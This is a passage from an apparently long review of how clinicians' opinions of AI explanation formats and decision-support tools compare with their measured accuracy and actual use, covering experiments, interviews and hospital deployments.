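| Accuracy | 97.3% | 95.5% | 96.8% | 96.4% |

Highlighted text was the most popular format, although four of the doctors could not choose a favourite. It ranked third for accuracy and workload. The doctors trusted tables least, but they worked fastest with them and were almost as accurate as they were with decision trees.

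The accuracy results don't show which format is best. The doctors made 220 decisions with each format and got about 214 right with the decision tree and 210 with the flowchart. That difference could easily be chance, and the researchers found no significant effect of format on accuracy. With so few mistakes, even a much better explanation could have improved accuracy only slightly. Chu and colleagues warn that the high accuracy and the three-option answers may have hidden an effect.

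The doctors' trust depended on how reliable the AI was. It fell from 4.66 with the more reliable AI to 2.72 with the less reliable one, a larger difference than between any two formats. Accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95.5%, so the doctors corrected most of the added errors or would have got those cases right anyway. The less reliable AI also slowed the doctors more with some formats than with others. The average time rose from 79 to 107 seconds with decision trees, but only from 85 to 91 with tables. The doctors may have spent the extra time checking, but the results do not show whether it helped.

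### Confidence in insulin doses

The insulin experiment by He and colleagues measured both opinion and performance, if a clinician's confidence in her own dose counts as an opinion of the format. The two rankings match, with confidence and accuracy both highest when the dose and explanation were shown together, but the explanation's contribution to accuracy was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. A second measure of accuracy gave the same result. Clinicians changed the dose in the same direction as the specialists and came within 20% of the specialists' figure in 81.9% of cases with the dose alone and 84.8% with the explanation added.

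### Three explanations and one decision in Pavia

At a hospital in Pavia, Italy, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten clinicians about software that predicts whether a patient with COVID-19 needs a hospital bed or can go home. For each patient the clinicians saw three explanations:

- a SHAP chart
- a small decision tree from a method called AraucanaXAI, which fits simple if-then rules to similar patients
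- a Bayesian network, a separate model that shows how the patient's features and the outcome depend on each other

The clinicians rated each explanation from 1 to 6 for how easy it was to understand and how much it helped them make a proper decision. SHAP scored highest on both and the Bayesian network lowest. The five infectious disease specialists chose SHAP as the most suitable explanation in 72% of cases. The other five clinicians worked in emergency medicine and chose SHAP in 44% of cases and the decision tree in 36%. One emergency doctor liked the tree because it resembled the flowcharts emergency doctors follow in their heads.

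The researchers chose cases so that the AI was wrong in half of them. The clinicians knew that some predictions were wrong, but still agreed with the AI 86% of the time. They must therefore have agreed with at least 72% of the wrong predictions, even if they agreed with every correct one. Two clinicians who had said beforehand that they were sceptical of AI each agreed with it 90% of the time.

The clinicians may have over-relied on the AI less than this result suggests. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and some of those decisions may have been mistaken or may have depended on information missing from the data. Interviews with two of the clinicians also suggested that the wrongly predicted cases were harder to judge. In addition, each clinician saw all the correct predictions before any of the wrong ones, which may have taught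 them to trust the AI. The researchers chose this order so that early mistakes would not prejudice the clinicians against the explanations.

The study can't show whether SHAP led to better decisions than the other two explanations, because the clinicians said whether they agreed with the prediction only after seeing all three. Bergomi and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend recording a decision before and after each explanation. They also suspect that SHAP's simplicity encourages over-reliance and that a decision tree, which takes more effort, may encourage critical thinking. In the interviews, two clinicians spent an average of 17 seconds on SHAP and more than 30 on the tree, but nobody has tested whether the extra time helped them catch errors.

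### The two rankings side by side

| Study | Opinion, best to worst | Performance, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Blood-ordering experiment | SHAP with interpretation, SHAP, result alone | Correctness not measured |
| Spitzer and colleagues | No clear difference in helpfulness | Step-by-step reasoning, bare diagnosis, differential diagnosis |
| Chu and colleagues | Trust: highlighted text, decision tree, flowchart, table | No detected difference |
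| He and colleagues | Confidence: dose with explanation, dose alone, no AI | Same order, but explanation not significantly better than dose alone |
| Bergomi and colleagues | SHAP, decision tree, Bayesian network | Not measured for each format |

None of these experiments found both a clear favourite among explanation formats and a clear difference in how often clinicians were right. They therefore give no good evidence that the favourite is the best format, and only weak evidence that it isn't. In Xu and colleagues' skin experiment, physicians listed the right diagnosis first most often when they saw a prediction without an explanation. The difference was not significant, but it is a further reason to doubt elaborate formats.

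### Experiments outside medicine

Researchers can recruit many more participants for tasks that need no medical training. In one such study, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca et al., 2020), people made decisions with an AI's help and rated how much they trusted and preferred it. Their ratings did not predict how well they performed on the same tasks.

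*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the highest-rated format was also the best. The researchers gave 80 people questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, that required reasoning about a written argument. Another 100 people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. The researchers chose the items so that the AI was right 60% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw a written explanation or the probability that the AI assigned to each option.

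| Task and format | Clarity (out of 5) | Trust (out of 5) | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, explanation by a language model | 4.40 | 4.45 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, explanation by an expert | 3.70 | 3.80 | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 3.74 | 4.00 | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
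| Puzzles, explanation by a language model | 3.50 | 3.95 | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 4.42 | 4.54 | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |

On the LSAT questions, the language model's explanations had the highest ratings and led to significantly more correct answers than any other format. People with these explanations also did better than the AI alone. They were the best at both accepting its right answers and correcting its wrong ones, so the result does not depend on how often the AI was right. The explanations probably helped because everything needed to check an LSAT argument is on the page, as it was for the lay people who interpreted radiology reports.

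On the puzzles, the format made no significant difference to accuracy. In a smaller puzzle experiment, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and finally its explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer, while average confidence hardly changed. The explanation then raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 without improving accuracy, which was 48.8%.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 320 people predicted either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o supplied a prediction, either alone or with an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language. Participants' accuracy did not differ detectably between the four versions.

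People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave neutral explanations than when it gave only predictions. The extremely persuasive explanations did not have this effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. A further analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which would explain why accuracy did not improve. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. Doctors rarely get that feedback, so persuasive wording might have more effect in a clinic.

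Marusich and colleagues also cite an experiment, similar to the blood-ordering study, in which a language model turned SHAP results into a short narrative. General users found the narrative more convincing than the SHAP output in 93% of cases and understood the model much better with it, but they did not agree with the AI more often.

### How a favourite can look like the best format by chance

Two unrelated rankings of three formats will have the same format in first place one time in three, and two unrelated rankings of four formats will match one time in four. Researchers usually collect several measures of opinion, which makes a match more likely. Chu and colleagues recorded trust, workload and preference. If these were unrelated to accuracy and to each other, the most accurate of four formats would still rank first on at least one of them 58% of the time.

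The decision tree had the lowest workload and the highest accuracy, followed on both measures by the table, highlighted text and flowchart. This is weak evidence that doctors decide best with the format that feels easiest, because the accuracy ranking rests on a handful of decisions and a few different answers would have changed it.

Small experiments can also miss a real link between the format clinicians prefer and the one that improves their accuracy. Twenty people who rate every format are often enough to detect a difference of one point on a five-point scale. But to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 70% to 73%, researchers would need about 3,500 independent decisions with each format. An experiment with a few hundred decisions will therefore often detect an effect on opinions but not on accuracy, even when the favourite format does improve accuracy slightly.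 This is a good reason to be cautious about the study of lung disease, which found no effect on accuracy.

### How correct advice favours persuasive formats

Even with larger samples, a test in which the AI's advice is mostly correct can make clinicians' favourite format look like the best one when they like it only because it is convincing. The earlier comparison of cautious and persuasive explanations showed that a persuasive format does better when the AI is usually right.

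The puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows how the ranking can change with real figures. People rated the probabilities above the written explanations and were slightly more accurate with them, 60.5% against 57.0%. But the AI was right only 60% of the time. If it had been right 80% of the time and people had responded to right and wrong answers as before, they would have been 68.1% accurate with probabilities and 70.6% with written explanations. The favourite would have dropped to second place without anyone changing their opinion or behaviour. (The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant to begin with.)

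Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting results for right and wrong advice separately, as Cohen and colleagues did. A hospital can then estimate how each format would perform with an AI as accurate as its own.

### What a review of clinicians' trust adds

Many studies of explanations measure trust but not performance. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) found ten studies published up to March 2023 that measured how explanations affect clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five and had no clear effect in three. In the other two, they could raise or lower trust depending on their form. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and they measured trust in different ways, from questionnaires to interviews. The review predates most research on explanations written by language models.

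The evidence suggests that developers can't assume adding an explanation will make clinicians trust a system more. Clear and relevant explanations tended to raise trust, while complex or contradictory ones could lower it.

Some of the reviewed studies also measured performance. In one, the confidence of 13 radiologists judging knee images was not associated with their accuracy. In another, 41 practitioners who prescribe chemotherapy found explanations easier to understand when they gave similar cases or described what would have changed the AI's recommendation. Explanations made these practitioners more inclined to accept recommendations but did not help them identify the wrong ones.

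The review classifies the second chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues as showing no effect on trust, although explanations made physicians who were not radiologists more accurate. A developer who looked only for a meaningful increase in trust would have rejected explanations that helped these physicians.

Rosenbacke argues for an appropriate level of trust, because too little leads clinicians to ignore good advice and too much leads them to accept bad advice. None of the ten studies tried to determine that level. A trust questionnaire cannot establish it, because the appropriate level depends on how often the AI is correct and whether the clinician can recognise when it is wrong.

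## Interviews and hospital use

Questionnaires record how much clinicians like an explanation but seldom why. Interviewers can ask what was wrong with it, and a hospital's computer logs show whether doctors use a tool. Neither interviews nor logs measure whether the tool improves decisions. Interviews only record clinicians' preferences, and in most of the interviews below, clinicians were judging prototypes they had never used on a patient.

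### Reasons that doctors already know

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 German cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist. Each saw the same patient's predicted risk of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure, with three explanations:

- a SHAP chart of seven blood values
- a table of counterfactuals, which are changes to the blood values that would lower the predicted risk
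- a short rule (an "anchor") naming two blood values that were enough to put the patient in the high-risk band

Twelve of the 15 clinicians ranked the SHAP chart first, and ten ranked the rule last. Ten complained that the rule was too simple or not very useful. "I don't need the AI to restate it," the internist said. Another critic agreed that the rule's two values were important, so a panel scoring relevance would probably have rated the rule highly. But one cardiologist said the rule would help in an unfamiliar specialty by showing which values matter.

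Eleven of the 15 nevertheless said something positive about the rule's usefulness. They liked its speed and clear cut-offs. At least six therefore found it useful but also thought it gave too little information, a complaint that a single question about usefulness would not have revealed.

Participants liked the SHAP chart partly because it confirmed what they expected. Ten said it matched their clinical experience, and one said the top factor was what they would have guessed. Such agreement may be a sensible reason to trust the model, but the doctor learns nothing new about the patient from it.

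Clinicians seem to want both confirmation and new information from AI. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians valued new insights that took context into account, while the AI experts prioritised performance figures.

### Reasons that suggest an action

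For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them a prototype alert. The alert warns up to eight hours before a patient deteriorates and lists the three factors that contributed most to the prediction.

Ten of the 14 participants wanted factors they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate or blood pressure. A senior nurse said that length of stay adds little, because staff already know that long stays bring complications. Three participants wanted the alert to name a likely cause, such as sepsis, instead of reporting only a raised temperature. The interviews contributed to the CLIX-M checklist.

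However, an explanation can suggest the wrong action. Six of the people Haas and colleagues interviewed thought the counterfactuals could help them choose a treatment. But the table showed the patient's risk falling if haemoglobin rose, and a cardiologist warned that this might prompt someone to give a transfusion, which would be the wrong step. The table also showed a lower risk with lower NT-proBNP, a protein that a strained heart releases, but the internist pointed out that doctors can't change it directly.

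These objections arise because a counterfactual describes how the model's output would change if a number in the data were different, not what would happen to the patient if a doctor changed that number. A panel that scores actionability therefore also has to judge whether the suggested action is a good one.

Six participants misread the table's three separate scenarios as successive measurements of one patient. Checking each number for accuracy would not have revealed this problem.

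### Unfamiliar cases and trusted tools

Six of the Australian clinicians said the need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient or the decision is. One nurse saw little need for an explanation when software assigns a bed, but more when it has to distinguish pneumonia from chronic lung disease. Two said less experienced staff need explanations more. An average rating over many routine cases could therefore understate the value of an explanation that matters only in a few difficult ones.

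Rahman and colleagues also tested how clinicians respond when two explanation methods disagree. For one patient, the first method listed the vital sign that had set off the alarm as the leading factor, while the second method did not include it among its three factors. The clinicians were mostly untroubled. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and a senior nurse said she would take the alarm seriously and look for the cause herself. This is reasonable when the main purpose of an alert is to bring someone to the bedside.

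But the predictions were correct in both scenarios the clinicians saw, so the interviews didn't test whether clinicians would treat a poor explanation as a sign of a false alarm.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations help establish trust in a new tool and matter less once clinicians have seen it perform well. This is plausible, since 11 of the 14 participants said their trust would depend on experience with the tool, and five of the German participants also described trust as a slow process. But the researchers interviewed each clinician only once, and none had used AI-driven decision support at work, so the clinicians were predicting their future behaviour. If those predictions are right, ratings collected when a hospital introduces a tool will overstate how much its explanations matter a year later.

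One junior doctor raised a different concern, that such tools could become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data on a screen more than a colleague's intuition. If so, a listed risk factor could influence a decision by helping one doctor win an argument with another. Scales on which clinicians rate their own use of an explanation would not measure this influence.

### Hospital summaries that doctors could ignore

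Studies of tools in daily use provide evidence about behaviour, but many of these tools write text for doctors to reuse and do not explain a risk prediction. MedAgentBrief, for example, drafts the account of a patient's hospital stay for the discharge summary. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), which covers an earlier test on 30 cases, describes the output as a one-line summary, a short narrative and a summary organised by medical problem. A final step looks for unsupported claims and adds citations.

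Grolleau and colleagues tried the system for ten weeks in a Stanford hospital unit and reported the results in *Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes of AI-Generated Hospital Course Summaries* (2026). According to epocrates, the software emailed drafts overnight to 11 physicians, who could use, edit or ignore them. It produced 1,274 drafts covering 384 discharges, and the physicians used AI text in 219 of those discharges (57%).

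The physicians also rated 100 summaries for safety. They judged that 88 had no potential for harm even if nobody edited them. They judged that one was likely to cause moderate harm, but two investigators later decided that it posed no risk. The physicians reported omissions in 25 summaries, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. Physicians can report only the omissions they notice, so the true number of omissions may be higher.

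The choice of summaries to rate probably matters more. Of the 100 rated summaries, 88 came from the 219 discharges in which physicians used the draft, and only 12 from the 165 in which they didn't. If physicians ignored some drafts because they were bad, the ratings make the system look safer than it was. Suppose 8 of the 88 used summaries and 4 of the 12 unused ones had some potential for harm. (The split is invented, but the total of 12 is real.) Applying those rates to all 384 discharges would put the share with potential for harm at about 20% instead of 12%.

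The physicians' estimates of time saved were also unreliable. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that more than 65% thought the tool saved time, and nearly a third put the saving at more than 15 minutes per summary. Computer logs, which allowed a comparison for seven physicians, showed that median time per summary fell for five and rose for two. The largest fall was 2.9 minutes, from 10.7 to 7.8. The logs may miss time spent reading notes elsewhere, but a 15-minute saving would be longer than the original 10.7 minutes. Physicians who misjudge how long their work takes may also misjudge whether a tool improves their decisions, which is harder to observe.

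The tool may still have helped the physicians. Their average burnout fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. However, there was no comparison group, and burnout worsened for two of the ten physicians who answered the survey. Relief from a tedious task is a good reason to use a draft, but it does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

### Drafted replies to patients

Hospitals also use language models to draft replies to patients' messages. These drafts do not list risk factors for a prediction either. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a study of more than 55,000 messages over ten months. Clinicians with access to drafts used them about 20% of the time, and response times improved by 7%.

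Hong, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Application of unified health large language model evaluation framework to In-Basket message* that human ratings are slow, expensive and variable. Some researchers therefore compare the draft with the message the clinician finally sent. *Poetic or Prosaic?* reports three such measures for the drafts clinicians used. BLEU and ROUGE-L, which count shared words and phrases, averaged 0.49 and 0.60 on scales from 0 to 1. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning, was above 0.9. The clinicians had evidently changed much of the wording but kept most of the meaning.

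BERTScore also correlated strongly with physicians' feedback on whether the drafts were effective and safe, but the two measures aren't independent. A physician who thinks a draft is good will leave most of it unchanged, so the final message will closely resemble it. If she overlooks a mistake, she may rate the draft highly and send the mistake to the patient, which raises both scores. The correlation therefore shows that physicians' opinions agree with their editing, but it doesn't show whether patients received better advice.

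Clinicians used the drafts less over time, even though they reported that the drafts saved time and mental effort. Favourable opinions did not predict continued use, let alone better replies.

### Cardiologists who disagree with an AI

EchoGo Pro analyses stress echocardiograms, which are ultrasound images of the heart taken before and during exertion or drug-induced stress. It reports whether the patient's risk of severe coronary artery disease is high or low, without producing a draft or a list of reasons. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, Mahdavi, White and colleagues compared its reports with cardiologists' readings for 854 patients in a randomised trial.

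The AI and the cardiologists agreed in 60% of cases. This figure is low mainly because the AI rejected 222 scans for poor image quality, while the cardiologists found only ten inconclusive. When both gave a definite reading, they agreed on 512 of 625 patients, or 82%. But most of these patients had normal readings, so high agreement was likely by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.30 when calculated from the published counts. The cardiologists read 115 of the 625 patients as positive, and the AI rated 38 of those 115 as high risk.

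These figures don't show who was right, or whether any cardiologist changed a diagnosis after seeing the AI's report. The cardiologists were looking for any part of the heart wall that moved abnormally under stress, while the AI was looking for signs of an artery narrowed by at least 70%, so the two could differ without either making a mistake.

The researchers surveyed 61 UK consultant cardiologists about hypothetical cases and AI tools in general. On average, the consultants said they would need to be 69% confident in a diagnosis of coronary disease to take no further action when an AI contradicted it. If they had found no disease and the AI had, they would need to be 65% confident. In the first case, consultants with more faith in AI needed more confidence, by about eight percentage points for each step on a five-point scale of faith in AI.

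The clinicians most often said they would order more tests, while others would ask a colleague or look again at the patient's records. Experiments that only let clinicians keep their answer or switch to the AI's leave out the option of seeking more information, which may be the most natural response in a hospital. It can catch errors by either the clinician or the AI, but extra tests cost money. Mahdavi and colleagues estimate that if false positives rose by one percentage point across the 61,000 stress echocardiograms performed in the UK each year, about 610 patients would have unnecessary investigations, at a cost of roughly £1.4 million.

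The researchers infer that cardiologists treat AI as an adviser and are not inclined to defer to it, which is how the consultants described themselves. But what doctors say they would do is weak evidence of how they behave, since more than a quarter of the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' first X-ray experiment always followed wrong advice.

### An emergency tool that doctors stopped opening

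The contrast between ratings and behaviour is sharper in the emergency department. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units. One unit had SHAKED, a decision support system built on several language models. Yesil describes its output as suggestions and does not mention a list of risk factors.

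Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% during the study. The odds that a physician would open the software also fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a physician with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight.

Yesil blames fatigue, which may well explain much of the decline within a shift. It is a less obvious explanation for the decline over four weeks, unless the doctors were also getting more tired each week. The novelty may have worn off, or the doctors may have learned which cases the tool could help with. The odds that they would use it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they were choosing their cases.

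Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the AI, but this could be due to chance. Any effect would be hard to see in unit-wide averages if doctors opened the tool for only some of their patients. Length of stay is also a poor measure of whether the decisions were correct, since a doctor can make the wrong decision quickly.

### Alerts that show risk factors

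None of these deployments tests AI-generated risk factors. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* describes the closest example, AICare, a system that hospitals have built into their daily work. AICare charts a patient's risk over time, lists the factors that most influence the prediction, and lets the clinician open each one to see how it has changed. A language model adds a written recommendation.

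The researchers tested the system with 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians, who worked on cases with and without it. With the system, their confidence rose significantly and their mental workload fell significantly, but their diagnostic accuracy stayed about the same. They had rated the list of risk factors highly. The study provides no evidence that the list improved accuracy, though 16 people are too few to rule out a modest gain.

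Senior clinicians spent more effort questioning the data behind the AI's reasoning, while junior clinicians used the system more to organise their own analysis. A high rating could therefore mean that the list was easy to challenge or easy to follow, a difference that matters greatly when the AI is wrong.

No published study of a sepsis or deterioration alert in routine use seems to link clinicians' ratings of the displayed factors to their actions or to patients' outcomes. A study showing that an alert saved lives would not fill this gap, because it would test the whole alert. Patients might benefit simply because a nurse came to the bedside sooner, whatever factors were displayed. To isolate the effect of displaying the factors, a hospital would have to show the same alert with them for some patients and without them for others.

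### Why use is hard to interpret

Hospitals tend to report use because software records it automatically, but use doesn't show whether the tool improved a decision. A physician may paste in an AI summary because it is accurate, because it saves typing or because she wants to leave sooner. She may also write her own summary after a draft reminds her of a diagnosis she had forgotten, and the log would then show no use even though the tool affected her work. The usage figure also falls when physicians rightly ignore bad drafts.

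Suppose the hospital's log for the woman with the new hip shows that her doctor opened the AI's list at 10:05 and ordered a scan at 10:20. The log doesn't show why the doctor ordered the scan. The false report of an earlier clot may have persuaded her, or the D-dimer she had already ordered may have come back positive at 10:15, in which case she would have ordered the scan anyway.

The experiments in earlier sections avoided this problem by recording a first answer or having some people work without the AI. Hospitals rarely do either. Writing down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output takes a busy doctor time, and it might change how she thinks about the patient. Comparing the months before and after a hospital adopts a tool is easier, but the patients, the staff and the season also change.

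Withholding the tool from some clinicians, as in the AI Consult study, works better, but it measures only the tool's average effect. It can't show which patients the tool helped, or whether the clinicians who rated its output highly were the ones whose decisions it improved.
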